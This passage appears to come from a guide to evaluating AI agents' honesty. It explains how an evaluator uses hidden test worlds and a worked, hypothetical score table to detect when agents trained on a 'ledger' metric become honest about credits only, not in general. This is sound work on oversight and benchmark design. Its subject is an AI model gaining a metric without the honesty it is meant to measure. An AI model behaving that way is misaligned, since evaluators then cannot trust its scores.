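The developer doesn't see the hidden worlds, the private information or the conversations. The evaluator runs both versions on hardware the developer doesn't control. When the evaluator retires a hidden family, it publishes that family's logs with a canary string and builds a replacement.

**What counts as decay.** The evaluator compares the two versions' scores. Here is one possible result.

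| Indicator | Public town, before → after | Hidden worlds, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True statements about credits | 80% → 95% | 78% → 92% |
| Honest answers about private information | 70% → 72% | 71% → 72% |

The ledger score rose by 14.5 points on average and the untrained score by 1.5, a gap of 13 points. If each score varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% margin of error for this gap is about 9 points. The evaluator wrote down beforehand that a gap above 9 points would count as decay. By that rule, the ledger score no longer measures honesty in general, although it still measures honesty about credits, even in worlds the agents have never seen.

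If the ledger score had instead risen to 95% in the public town but stayed at 78% in the hidden worlds, the agents would have learned something specific to the town. This comparison uses only one indicator, so its margin is about 13 points.

Another explanation for the first result is that honesty about private information is harder to improve. The evaluator can test this by running the older version a few more times with a prompt that tells it to be honest about everything. If the untrained score then rises well above 70%, the measure can detect improvement, and the flat result after training is more convincing.

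A gap below 9 points wouldn't show that the ledger score was still sound, because with 40 runs the evaluator would miss a real gap of 13 points about one time in five, and smaller gaps more often. If the evaluator finds decay and the developer responds by training its agents to answer honestly about private information, the evaluator will need a new indicator that the agents haven't been trained on for the next round.
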